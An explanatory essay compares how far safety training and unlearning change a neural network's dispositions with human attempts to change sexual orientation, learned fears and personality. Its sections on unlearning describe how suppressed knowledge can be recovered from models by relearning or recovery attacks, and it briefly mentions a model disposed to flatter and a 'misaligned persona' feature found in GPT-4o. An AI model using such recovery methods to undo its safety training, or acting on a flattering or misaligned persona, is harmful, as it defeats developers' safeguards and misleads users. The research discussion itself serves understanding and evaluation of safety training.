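# Can training change a neural network's dispositions more deeply than people can change theirs?

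## What counts as changing a disposition

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which store everything it has learned. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on neural networks. Before releasing a chatbot, a developer usually gives its network safety training, a late and comparatively small round of training meant to make it refuse harmful requests and behave as the developer intends. Researchers disagree about how deeply this changes the network. Safety training may change what the network tends to do, or it may only suppress some behaviour while leaving its cause in place.

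Some writers who suspect that training changes networks only shallowly compare it with conversion therapy. Attempts to change people's sexual orientation have mostly altered what people do or report, with little sign of change in whom they find attractive. These writers reason that if years of effort leave a person's attractions in place, a short course of safety training may well leave a network's tendencies in place too.

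Plasticity is the capacity of a brain or network to change through further experience or training. A network appears to have far more of it than an adult human, since a developer can rewrite every weight in a network but nobody can reset the connections in a person's brain. This difference is a reason to doubt the comparison between people and networks, although small safety updates appear to leave most of the earlier model in place. Whether the human finding predicts anything about networks therefore depends on how much training actually changes them, and also on what "changing a disposition" means, which is less clear than it sounds.

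A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations, including new ones. The stock example in philosophy is a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck even if it stays in a cupboard and nobody ever strikes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

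The word "disposition" does not imply experience or a self. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, notes that even the spin, charge and mass of particles appear to be dispositional. Calling a language model disposed to refuse certain requests attributes no more inner life to it than calling a glass fragile does. Impressive behaviour would not show that the model has an inner life either. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that even extraordinary competence is surprisingly weak evidence about whether a system is conscious.

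### How training changes a network

Suppose a network has only two weights, which start at 1 and −0.5, and receives each question as a pair of numbers. It multiplies the first number by the first weight and the second by the second weight, then adds the results. A total above zero means "yes" and a total below zero means "no". Question A is the pair (1, 1), so its total is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5, which means "yes".

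Now the trainer wants a firm no to question A, say a total of −1. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the wanted one. The gap here is 1.5, so if we use the square of the gap as the loss, the loss is 2.25. For each weight, the trainer's software calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together are the gradient. Each slope here is twice the gap times the question's number, or 3 for both weights. A gradient step moves every weight against its slope, by an amount that the trainer sets. With a step size of 0.25, each weight falls by 0.75, to 0.25 and −1.25. Question A now gives 0.25 − 1.25 = −1.

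Question B, the pair (2, 1), played no part in the training, but the step changed its answer because B uses the same weights as A. Before the step, the output for B was 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5, a yes. Afterward it was 2 × 0.25 + 1 × (−1.25) = −0.75, a no. The output for question C, the pair (1, −1), also started at 1.5, but it stayed there (0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5) because the two weight changes cancel out. Testing only question A would not have revealed either result.

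A large language model has billions of weights arranged in many layers, but it learns by the same kind of step. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts each next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word or fragment that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so the steps change the weights most where the prediction was worst.

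A pretrained model can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant. Fine-tuning turns it into one by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did this in early 2022. It trained a model on chat sessions that people had written as examples of good assistance, then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's responses. It used the rankings for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes well-rated responses more likely. Safety training is also fine-tuning. All fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the pretrained network remains afterward.

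### Suppression, removal and replacement

When a fine-tuned model stops doing something it used to do, such as flattering whoever is asking, the old tendency may have been suppressed, removed or replaced. If it was suppressed, whatever produced the flattery remains and the flattery can return, even if the model now has a frank manner. If it was removed, whatever produced the flattery is gone, and regaining it would take about as much learning as acquiring it did in the first place. If it was replaced, the old tendency is gone and a new one, perhaps towards frank criticism, operates in its place across situations that the training never covered.

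Two networks can behave the same way now and still have different dispositions. In the two-weight example, a network with weights of 0.25 and −1.25 answers question A with −1, and so does a network with weights of −1 and 0. On question C, their totals are 1.5 and −1, so the first answers yes and the second answers no. Repeating question A would never reveal this difference. A real test suite has more questions, but it can still miss differences that appear only on questions it leaves out.

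Something similar happens in full-sized models. Unlearning is training applied to a finished model to make it lose a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour. In one experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), experimenters asked an unlearned model questions such as the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. Unlearning had strongly suppressed the model's ability to produce the usual wording of an answer. When the experimenters supplied that wording and left only the name to fill in, the model gave the correct name about nine times in ten. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the wording around the name, not the name itself. This is one experimental set-up, and other methods may remove more of the knowledge, but it shows that a model can retain information after it stops giving it in answers.

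Surveys of unlearning make similar distinctions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes behavioural suppression, weakening of the model's internal representations, and true forgetting, in which the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the material. It classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression and calls true forgetting an open challenge. *SoK* (2025) instead sorts methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. Those intended to remove it change the weights, while those intended to suppress it can act at any point from input to output. Intention is a poor guide to results, though, because a method meant to remove knowledge can change the weights and still only suppress it.

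Philosophers noticed long before there were language models that a thing's behavior doesn't always match its dispositions. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, yet most people would say that it is still fragile. The packing masks the disposition. A thing can also behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, but it has no disposition to do so. A chatbot whose refusals all come from a separate filter would be like the dish, because it refuses even though the network behind the filter has no disposition to refuse.

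Philosophers disagree about whether something internal to an object can mask its dispositions. This matters for safety training, which changes the network's own weights, so whatever blocks the old behaviour becomes part of the network. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss people who are supposed to follow a rule but sometimes fail to. They argue that we can't appeal to a masked disposition in such cases if the interfering factors are fairly permanent and internal to the person. By that reasoning, a model with a durable internal block has lost the old disposition. Other philosophers accept internal masks.

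The dispute matters less here than it might seem. Lewis described the packed glass more specifically, as disposed to break when struck *without the packing*. One can likewise say that a model is disposed to flatter when a certain internal block fails. Whether that counts as "still having" the disposition is partly a choice of words, but experimenters can measure how easily the block fails and how much learning it takes to bring the flattery back.

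### Four checks

Four kinds of evidence bear on which outcome has occurred, and they apply, with some adjustment, to people as well as to networks.

One test is how the model behaves in new situations. If safety training consisted of short questions in English, the tester tries long tasks, other languages, and disguised requests. Suppression tends to leave gaps, as with question C, where the update left the old answer in place. Replacement should hold even in situations far from the training material. The tester has to try a wide range of situations, because fine-tuning can alter behaviour far from anything in its data. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Evans's leading explanation is that fine-tuning sometimes changes the model's conception of the character it is playing, even when each training example looks harmless. A clean result is always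 provisional, because no one can try every situation.

Another test is whether the old behaviour returns after a change of setting. A person who has changed under pressure from a clinic or a congregation may change back after leaving it. For a network, the equivalent is to remove the instructions that accompanied the new behaviour, or to train it further on unrelated material, and then check for the old behaviour. If it comes back without being retaught, it was never removed. If it stays away, the case that it was removed is stronger, though effective suppression might also survive the change.

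The relearning test is more direct. Researchers retrain the network on a little of the old material and see whether the lost behaviour returns faster than it was first learned. Psychologists have long measured human memory in this way, since a list that someone can no longer recite may still take fewer repetitions to learn again. Suppose a network needed 1,000 examples to learn to flatter, and later training stopped the flattery completely. If 20 examples bring it back, relearning took 98 per cent fewer examples, which is hard to explain unless most of the machinery was still there. If it takes 950, only 5 per cent fewer, the natural reading is that the later training removed the machinery. A figure of 400 would suggest that the later training weakened the machinery without removing it.

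Retraining can create a disposition as well as reveal one, so the return of flattery doesn't show that the network was still disposed to flatter. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a dead electrical wire is fitted with a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire by touching it will find that it conducts, though it was dead until the test. Retraining can have the same effect, since enough examples will teach any capable network to flatter. The useful evidence is how many examples the network needs, and the best comparison is a twin network with the same history except that it never learned to flatter. If the twin learns flattery in 25 examples, then relearning it in 20 is unremarkable, and the original 1,000 shows only that the network learned more slowly earlier in its training. A figure of 950 can also mislead, if the later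 training has left the network slow to learn anything.

Unlearning methods have done poorly on tests of this kind. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) put several common methods through an attack designed to recover hidden knowledge. For facts learned in pretraining, the attack restored at least 88 per cent of the model's original accuracy, whichever method had been used. The strictest version of a relearning test retrains the model on some of the lost facts and then tests it on others, so that the retraining cannot have supplied the answers. Recovery tests can also change which method looks best. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that stronger suppression alone does not necessarily mean better removal.

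It would be unethical to run a relearning test on a person's sexual orientation. Studies of people have to rely on relapse instead, which is weaker evidence because nobody controls what happens to the person in the meantime.

The remaining check is to look for evidence inside the system. In people, this mostly means bodily responses that are harder to control than speech. In a network, researchers can read every weight and every activation (a number the network computes while producing an answer), but there are billions of these numbers and they are hard to interpret on their own. To make sense of GPT-4o's activations, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. It found one feature that it linked to a "misaligned persona". If the feature behind an old behaviour is still active when the behaviour is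 absent, that suggests suppression but doesn't prove it, because the feature may no longer influence what the network does. The evidence is much stronger if the behaviour appears or disappears when a researcher switches the feature on or off.

### What "more achievable" can mean

Whether deep change is more achievable in a network than in a person combines three questions, which may have different answers: whether such a change is possible at all, whether it takes little effort, and whether it lasts.

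A developer can remove a disposition from a network by overwriting all of its weights with those of another network that never had it. Nothing comparable exists for people, so it is almost trivially true that a network's dispositions can be changed more deeply than a person's. But overwriting the weights hardly counts as changing the network, just as buying a new glass doesn't count as repairing the old one, and it shows little about what ordinary training achieves.

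Most of the practical argument is about how many examples and how much computing time a change takes, and how much damage it does. A method that wrecks a network will remove any disposition along with the network's other abilities, so a fair comparison has to consider what else survived. The 88 per cent figure comes from unlearning that kept the model's performance on other tasks. *SoK* says that true removal often requires changes to all of the weights, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful. So although training can change every weight, it may be difficult to change a disposition precisely.

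Whether a change lasts is a separate question, and here plasticity is a disadvantage for the network. In the two-weight example, one gradient step turned the answer to question A from yes to no. One more step, towards the old total of 0.5, returns the weights to exactly 1 and −0.5. Other things equal, a system that is easy to change is also easy to change back, whether by someone who wants the old behaviour or as a by-product of training on something else. A person who is hard to change may be more likely to stay changed. So a network could be capable of more change than a person, and change with less effort, but its changes could still be less permanent.

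## Attempts to change sexual orientation

People have tried to change their sexual orientation by praying, avoiding anyone they found attractive, talking to counsellors and, in earlier decades, undergoing electric shocks. Researchers call these sexual orientation change efforts. Most involve no therapist, although "conversion therapy" is the better-known term. *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination of the Impact of Self-Initiated Sexual Orientation* (Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues, 2026) reports that private effort, religious devotion and church counselling are all more common than psychotherapy. *The scope and nature of sexual orientation and gender identity and expression* (Kinitz, Salway and colleagues, 2021) cites Canadian estimates that 20 per cent of gay, bisexual and other sexual minority men had experienced some kind of change effort by 2019, and 8 per cent had experienced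 conversion therapy in a narrower sense.

Sexual orientation involves attraction (whom a person desires), behaviour (whom they have sex with) and identity (what they call themselves), and these don't always match. Suppose a man who is attracted only to men marries a woman, stops having sex with men and starts calling himself heterosexual. His behaviour and identity have changed, but he may be as attracted to men as ever. Attraction is the disposition here, so a study that measures only behaviour or identity can't show whether the disposition has changed.

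### The evidence before 2026

*Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009), a report by an American Psychological Association task force, reviewed the peer-reviewed studies published in English between 1960 and 2007. It found that many of them did not clearly distinguish orientation from identity or behaviour. It concluded that orientation is unlikely to change, but that some people do change their identity, values or behaviour, sometimes only for a while. Some learned to ignore or tolerate their attractions. Others lived outwardly heterosexual lives with a partner of the other sex, though this was less common among people with no earlier heterosexual experience.

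The task force found little good evidence, with only a few true experiments or near-experiments, all from 1969 to 1978. Only one of them compared people who received a treatment with people who did not. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether a change came from the treatment or from something else, such as the strong motivation that brought people to treatment. None of the studies from 1999 to 2007 was good enough to show whether change efforts worked or were safe.

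The task force therefore relied mainly on the early experiments. Participants continued to feel attracted to their own sex and reported no significant, verifiable increase in attraction to the other sex. Some became less physically aroused by sexual stimuli, but few studies gave strong evidence that laboratory effects carried over into daily life. Weaker arousal also wouldn't show a change of orientation. The side effects of the aversive treatments included a loss of sexual feeling, so some treatments may have reduced sexual desire in general.

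The task force found that convincing evidence of changed behaviour, like that of changed attraction, was rare in the early experiments. They therefore only weakly support the common claim that change efforts alter behaviour, if not attraction.

The best-known claim of success came from the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who had played a key role in removing homosexuality from his profession's manual of mental disorders in 1973, according to Psychiatric News. In 2003, he published a study of 200 people who said they had changed from homosexual to heterosexual, at least to some degree. The sociologist Donald Sullins, who defends change efforts, summarises the results in *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects of Therapy-Assisted Sexual Orientation* (2026). Eleven per cent of the men and 37 per cent of the women told Spitzer they no longer felt any same-sex attraction,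 and nearly all the participants said they had stopped having sex with people of their own sex.

Spitzer later wrote in a letter to the journal, *Spitzer Reassesses His 2003 Study of Reparative Therapy of Homosexuality* (2012), that he now considered the main criticisms of the study largely correct. The Associated Press (2012) quoted his explanation that "there was no way to determine if the subject's accounts of change were valid", and his apology for making unproven claims. The journal did not retract the paper, as Retraction Watch's *Controversial homosexuality “reparative therapy” paper staying put despite author’s regrets* reported at the time. Spitzer withdrew his conclusion, but nobody showed that his data were false, and his interviews are still evidence that these people described themselves as changed. Sullins points out that the reversal followed pressure from activists, and that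 some participants resented the suggestion that they had been dishonest. But the flaw Spitzer identified doesn't depend on his motives or on anyone's dishonesty, since honest people can misremember what they felt years ago.

For seven years, the psychologists Stanton Jones and Mark Yarhouse followed people who were seeking change through religion. They asked participants about their attractions at the start and again later, to avoid relying on memory, and published the results in 2007 and 2011. *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (Sullins, 2024) describes the outcome as favourable, with just over half of 63 participants reporting some increase in heterosexual attraction, romantic thoughts and fantasies. Lefevor and colleagues, who include Yarhouse, say that the people who reported change still appear to be a minority. The two descriptions may refer to different things, since a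 small increase in attraction to the other sex is much less than a change of orientation.

Jones and Yarhouse had no comparison group of people who were not trying to change. The changes in their study also seem to have come when people first began trying. The first months of effort may have had an effect that later effort could not add to. But the timing would also fit early hope, or a change in the words people used for feelings that had stayed the same.

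### A study that followed people for two years

Lefevor and colleagues designed their study, published in August 2026, to avoid several of these problems. The team included religious and non-religious researchers, conservatives and liberals, and heterosexual and LGBTQ+ people, so that no single view of change efforts would shape the work. They publicly registered their questions and planned analyses, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. They surveyed the same people in 2022 and 2024 and compared those who were trying to change with those who were not.

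All participants were current or former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The researchers chose this population because its members are more likely than other sexual minorities to have tried to change their orientation. This let the researchers find such people without advertising for them. About three quarters of the participants had tried at some point. Of the 315 people who answered the questions about change efforts in both 2022 and 2024, 43 were still trying in 2022 or had stopped within the previous year. In 2024, only 16 of those 43 were still trying or had recently stopped.

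The survey asked people how strongly they were attracted to men and to women at the time, on a seven-step scale from "none" to "very strong". The researchers calculated the change from these ratings instead of asking people whether they had changed. This makes it harder for people to report the change they were hoping for, though they could still understate an unwelcome attraction.

Same-sex attraction initially averaged about 6.1, close to "strong", both among people who were trying to change and among those who were not. Over two years, the average rose by 0.04 of a step in the first group and fell by 0.03 of a step in the second. Neither change was meaningfully different from zero. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how their sexual aversion, behaviour or attraction to the other sex changed. The published averages for attraction to the other sex don't agree well across tables,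 so only the lack of a significant difference is safe to rely on. Same-sex sexual activity rose by similar amounts in both groups.

Lack of motivation doesn't explain why the attempts failed. In 2022, people who were trying to change averaged 3.7 on a six-point measure of the wish to be exclusively heterosexual, compared with 2.0 for people who weren't.

Only 39 people who were trying to change gave enough information for the analysis of attraction. A standard calculation from the published figures suggests that the true average change for people like them is probably between a fall of 0.2 of a step and a rise of 0.3. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but a few people could still have changed a lot. If two of the 39 had dropped by three steps and nobody else had moved, the average would have fallen by only 0.15, which is too little to distinguish from no change in a group this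 small.

The study began with people who were already trying to change, some of whom may have been trying for years. If Jones and Yarhouse were right that change tends to come early, it could have happened before the first survey. Most of the 43 stopped trying during the two years, so the result is weak evidence about what two years of steady effort would do. The study also mainly compares recent effort with past effort rather than with no effort, because most of the comparison group had tried to change at some earlier time.

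The study has other limits. Only 57 per cent of the people surveyed in 2022 took part again in 2024, and those whose attractions had changed might have had less reason to return to a survey of sexual minorities. Most participants were white. Most also already identified as gay, lesbian, bisexual or queer in 2022, so many may have given up on change before the study began. The survey didn't record whether anyone had seen a therapist or joined an organised programme. Participants' efforts might have ranged from years of counselling to avoiding certain friends, so the result doesn't test any particular therapy.

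The study also examined possible harms of trying to change. In 2022, people who were trying to change averaged 9.7 on a 27-point depression scale, compared with 6.9 for the others. By 2024, both groups had improved, to 7.8 and 5.9, but a small-to-medium gap remained (d = 0.39, a difference of about two fifths of the typical spread between individuals). Lefevor and colleagues take this as evidence that change efforts can have lasting effects on depression. The evidence is suggestive, but the gap already existed when the study began, and nobody had measured depression before the efforts started. Depression might have led some people to try to change, or the strain of living in a disapproving community might have caused both. The combined test of depression, suicidality, well-being and general health found no significant difference in 2024.

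### People who say that they have changed

Sullins (2024) reports much more change. He reanalyzed an online survey of 72 American men who had finished their change efforts. The men rated their current attractions and their attractions six months before they sought help. Sixty-three rated their earlier attractions on the homosexual side of the scale. Of these, 23 now placed themselves on the heterosexual side, 31 were still on the homosexual side, and nine were in the middle. So about a third of the whole sample reported crossing from one side to the other.

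Even among those 23, attraction didn't disappear. On average, their same-sex fantasies fell from between weekly and almost daily to about once a year. All 23 said they now almost never had sex with men, but they reported no significant increase in sex with women. Sullins thinks this reflects religious norms that forbid homosexual acts but not attraction, and more than eight in ten of the men attended religious services at least weekly. Only two of the 72 reported going from exclusively homosexual to exclusively heterosexual, and Sullins acknowledges that those two may have misread the question.

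Sullins's 2026 survey covered 183 people in 30 countries. Among those who had once felt strong same-sex attraction, 39 of 101 men and 44 of 50 women said that it was now low or absent. Among men who had therapy related to their orientation, 17 of 44 reported this shift, compared with 12 of 22 men who had no therapy. Among men whose therapy was meant to change their attractions, eight of 26 reported it. These differences were not statistically significant, and Sullins suggests that men who found change harder may have been more likely to seek therapy. Women showed the opposite pattern, with a shift reported by 24 of 25 who had such therapy and three of five who had none, but five women are too few to support a strong conclusion.

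These surveys should be taken seriously as descriptions of people's lives, and some people in them sincerely describe their attractions as much weaker than before. They also include people who have stopped identifying as gay, lesbian or bisexual, whom other studies tend to miss because they recruit only people who currently identify that way. Sullins also has a reasonable answer to the charge that his respondents reported what they wanted to be true. Among the men in his 2026 survey, 16 reported the highest level of same-sex attraction both before and after, while only five reported going from the highest level to none, which would be an unlikely result if they were determined to claim success.

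But neither survey can show how often change efforts succeed. The 2026 survey invited people whose same-sex attraction or behaviour had already fallen, or who had stopped identifying as gay, lesbian or bisexual. Suppose 1,000 people try to change and 50 end up with much weaker same-sex attraction. If a survey invited only those 50, everyone who answered would report success, though the true success rate was 5 per cent. The 2024 sample was less extreme, since it included men who reported no change, but it came from therapy networks and religious organisations, and people who had left those groups in disappointment would have been harder to reach.

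The choice of starting point can also exaggerate change. The 2026 survey compared the past year with the period when same-sex attraction was strongest. Anyone whose attractions vary will usually be below their peak, whether or not they ever tried to change. Asking about the six months before someone sought help has a milder version of the same problem, because people tend to seek help when things are at their worst. Sullins notes that his 2024 figures suggest some regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high readings to be followed by more ordinary ones.

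Memory can also distort these reports. Someone who has spent years in a community that expects change has reason to remember the past as worse than it was, and Lefevor and colleagues point out that people who gave up may remember their efforts as more harmful than they seemed at the time. Sullins objects that researchers readily accept self-reports when someone comes out as gay. He has a point about consistency, but someone who comes out is usually describing their present attractions, while the disputed claim is that a particular effort caused attractions to change. Testing that claim requires a comparison with people who made no such effort.

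The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Sullins argues that orientation includes behaviour and identity as well as attraction, and that a religious man who no longer has sex with men has achieved his goal. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that his disposition changed, because resisting a lasting attraction is close to what suppression means. Some psychologists doubt that therapy can change orientation because men's physical arousal patterns appear not to shift from one sex to the other. Measuring arousal is the nearest human equivalent to looking inside a network. Sullins accepts that, if a shift in arousal is the standard, his data are consistent with none of the 72 men having changed. Even *Reassessing Sexual Orientation Change Efforts* (Ahmed and Kakamad, 2025), a sympathetic editorial, calls his results modest and demographically limited.

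### Attractions that change without effort

Sexual attraction sometimes changes over a lifetime without anyone trying to change it. Researchers call this sexual fluidity. Studies often find it to be more common among women, as Sullins notes, and among people attracted to more than one sex, according to Lefevor and colleagues. Defenders of change efforts sometimes argue that if orientation can change by itself, it isn't fixed, and people should be able to change it deliberately.

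Sexual attractions can shift, but it doesn't follow that people can change them deliberately. Children grow taller, for example, but no child can do so by trying. A change shows only that some process can produce it, not that anyone knows how to start that process or choose its direction. A woman whose attractions shift at 40 may have done nothing to cause it and may have no way to reverse it.

Fluidity can also make an ineffective method look effective. In the example above, 50 of the 1,000 people who tried to change ended up with much weaker same-sex attraction. Suppose that 50 of another 1,000 similar people changed in the same way without trying. The effort then made no difference, although the first 50 really did change and would have good reason to believe that their effort was the cause. Interviewing them would not reveal the mistake, even if they answered honestly.

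Sexual fluidity may explain some of the reported successes. Lefevor and colleagues suggest that certain cases are shifts within a fluid or bisexual orientation, and in the 2024 survey by Sullins, 70 of the 72 men reported some attraction to both sexes before their efforts to change, afterwards or both times. For someone with mixed attractions, a change in the balance might look like a change of orientation. In Lefevor and colleagues' own data, individual answers moved up and down between 2022 and 2024 in both groups, though the averages hardly changed. Some of that movement could be real fluidity, but some could just as well be people choosing a slightly different point on the scale for the same feeling. Most people in their sample were attracted to one gender, so it may have shown less fluidity than a sample with more bisexual people would.

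### What the studies establish

These studies support, at most, the conclusion that the methods people have tried have not been shown to change whom they are attracted to. Those methods include prayer, self-control, counselling and aversive conditioning, and an untested method could turn out differently. Nor do the studies prove that the methods never work, because most were too poor to settle the matter and the best recent one could have missed a few real changes among its 39 people. Behaviour and identity are separate questions from attraction. Some people do change what they call themselves, and many of those who report success say that they have stopped having sex with people of their own sex, although the early experiments and the 2026 study by Lefevor and colleagues give little reason to think that change efforts reliably bring this about.

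This is weaker than the claim that sexual orientation cannot change, which is false for at least some people, whose orientation shifts over time. Any argument from people to neural networks that assumes orientation cannot change therefore relies on a premise that studies of people have not established.

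## Human traits that treatment does shift

Sexual orientation may not be a typical human disposition. If it is unusually resistant to change, an argument that relies on it alone will make people seem more rigid than they are. Therapists have spent decades trying to change people's fears, habits and temperaments. Learned fears and personality traits are useful comparisons because researchers have followed both through treatment in hundreds of studies, and both appear to shift.

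### How a learned fear fades and returns

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then receives a shock to its feet. After several repetitions, the tone alone frightens it. The experimenter then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the fear fades until the rat no longer reacts. Psychologists call this extinction, and exposure therapy for phobias relies on the same principle. Someone who fears spiders spends time near one, nothing bad happens, and the fear subsides.

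The psychologist Mark Bouton argues in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002) that the rat has not unlearned the connection between the tone and the shock, because its fear can return even if the two are never paired again.

Sometimes the fear returns simply because time passes, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment in which Quirk extinguished rats' fear of a tone and then left them in their home cages for up to 14 days. The longer the rats waited, the more fear they showed when they heard the tone again, although nothing had retaught them the fear.

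A change of place can also bring the fear back, an effect called renewal. If a rat learns the fear in one chamber and loses it in another, the tone usually frightens it again once it is back in the first chamber. The fear also returns, though less strongly, in a third chamber where the rat has never heard the tone, so leaving the place where the fear faded can be enough. Longer treatment doesn't reliably prevent renewal. In one experiment that Bouton describes, rats heard the tone with the shock eight times and then without it 84 times. Their fear had disappeared after about 20 of the 84 trials, but it still returned in the original chamber.

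The third route is a new shock, delivered without the tone. When the rat next hears the tone, often a day later, it is afraid again, an effect psychologists call reinstatement. Bouton reports that the shock is much less likely to increase fear of a tone that never went through extinction, so general nervousness probably doesn't explain the effect.

His explanation is that the rat learns during extinction that the tone is safe, and stores this alongside the old lesson that the tone means a shock. The setting then determines which lesson the rat acts on. The old lesson carries over easily to new places and times, while the new one is more like an exception that holds only where the rat learned it. This would explain why less of the fear returns if the experimenter presents a cue from the extinction sessions just before the test.

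The same thing happens when rats learn a different response to the tone. Experimenters paired the tone with shock, then with food, until the rats responded to it as a signal for food. The fear had returned when the experimenters played the tone 28 days later, so the new response had not replaced it.

People show similar effects. In a study by Mystkowski and colleagues, which Bouton summarises, students who feared spiders had one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on an outdoor patio. A week later, about 30 per cent of the distress they had lost returned when they faced the spider in the other place, compared with about 7.5 per cent in the same place. In another study, social drinkers repeatedly saw and smelled beer without drinking it, until their urge to drink and their salivation declined. Between 69 and 92 per cent of that decline disappeared in a different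 room.

### Whether any of the old fear is gone

Many researchers share Bouton's view. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* describes the cortex as inhibiting fear memories rather than erasing them. In *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 242 human studies and also described the fear memory as competing with an extinction memory. The studies differed too much to average, so the review gives no estimate of how much fear usually returns.

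Some evidence suggests that extinction also weakens the original memory. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* points out that fear usually returns only in part, and that extinction changes the connections between brain cells in ways that resemble a weakening of the earlier learning. The partial return is not decisive, since a rat that still partly remembers that the tone is safe would also show only part of its old fear. The changes in the connections are harder to explain if extinction leaves the old memory untouched.

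Brain scans have not settled how much of the original fear memory remains after treatment. Researchers suspect that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds back fear responses that arise in the amygdala, a deeper structure. Many of the scanning studies that Anderson and colleagues list implicate this frontal region when people encounter the old cue again, but several implicate no region at all. Even a consistent pattern would show only that something was restraining the fear, not how much of the memory was left.

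Relearning tests give mixed results too. Bouton cites an experiment in which rabbits learned to blink at a signal, lost the response through extinction, and then relearned it much faster than rabbits new to the signal learned it. Fast relearning like this is good evidence that something survived extinction. But after many extinction trials, rats can relearn a fear of a tone more *slowly* than they first learned it, even when other tests show that the old memory is still there. Bouton thinks the rats are still acting on the lesson that the tone is safe, which interferes with relearning. Moving them to a new setting makes relearning less slow. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that the original learning is gone.

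By these checks, ordinary extinction mainly suppresses the original fear, though it may also weaken it somewhat. It can still be a good treatment. Therapists can hold sessions in the places where the fear causes trouble, add booster sessions later, and give people reminders to carry. In rats, extinction in three different chambers reduced renewal in a new one but probably didn't eliminate it.

### Attempts to change the original memory

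A treatment might work better if it altered the old memory instead of adding a competing one. Some researchers believe that recalling a memory can briefly make it unstable, so that the brain has to store it again, a process they call reconsolidation. If they are right, disrupting reconsolidation could weaken the memory itself.

*Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* describes a 2010 experiment in which Schiller and colleagues tested this in people. Participants learned to fear a picture that came with a shock to the wrist, and the researchers measured their fear through changes in how well their skin conducted electricity. The next day, everyone went through extinction. One group had a reminder of the feared picture ten minutes beforehand, another six hours beforehand, and a third had none. A day later, fear returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups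 but not in the ten-minute group. The six-hour group is an important comparison because it had the same reminder, but too early for the memory to still be unstable during extinction.

Other laboratories have struggled to repeat this. *Are fear memories erasable?* mentions two further human experiments that succeeded, one by Ågren and colleagues and one by Oyarzun and colleagues, and several attempts that failed. Some researchers had suggested that the attempts failed because they used pictures of things that people readily learn to fear, which might produce more stubborn memories. The paper therefore reports one experiment with such pictures and another with neutral ones. Fear returned in both, whether or not participants had a reminder before extinction.

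A different approach uses propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline. Merel Kindt's laboratory in Amsterdam reported that the drug reduced a learned fear if people took it after a reminder that contained a single surprise. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, 2022) tried to repeat the result in the same laboratory and found no sign of the effect, although other features of their data make the failure hard to interpret. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* also reports that propranolol after a reminder left a learned fear of spider or gun pictures as strong as before.

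Supporters can reply that the memories in the failed experiments never became unstable. They may be right, but nobody has established which reminders make a memory unstable, so supporters could explain away any failure this way, even if the theory is wrong. A success wouldn't prove erasure either, because a fear that stays away for one day might return after a month. Removing a learned fear from a person may be possible, but no one has shown a dependable way to do it.

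### Personality change through treatment

Personality traits are broader dispositions than a fear of one tone or one animal. Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions, and low neuroticism is also called emotional stability.

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention*, published in 2017 by the psychologist Brent Roberts and his colleagues, combined 207 studies that measured traits before and after an intervention, usually psychotherapy or medication. According to Healio (2017), the studies included 20,024 people with an average age of 36. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by d = 0.37, which on the usual reading is a little over a third of the typical spread between individuals. Emotional stability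 increased most, followed by extraversion. The Psychologist reported that the increase in emotional stability was about half of what people typically gain over a lifetime.

An average change of this size leaves someone's personality largely the same. For example, a man who is less emotionally stable than 84 per cent of people and improves by 0.37 standard deviations will still be less stable than about 74 per cent of them. Healio quotes Roberts making the same point about extraversion: "You're not taking an introvert and making them into an extravert."

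Roberts says in his account of the review that most of the change happened in the first month of treatment and that it levelled off after three months. When researchers followed people for well over a year after therapy ended, the change showed no sign of fading. People with anxiety disorders changed most and people with substance-use problems least. No type of therapy was clearly better than the others, but the studies averaged only 91 participants, too few to detect small differences.

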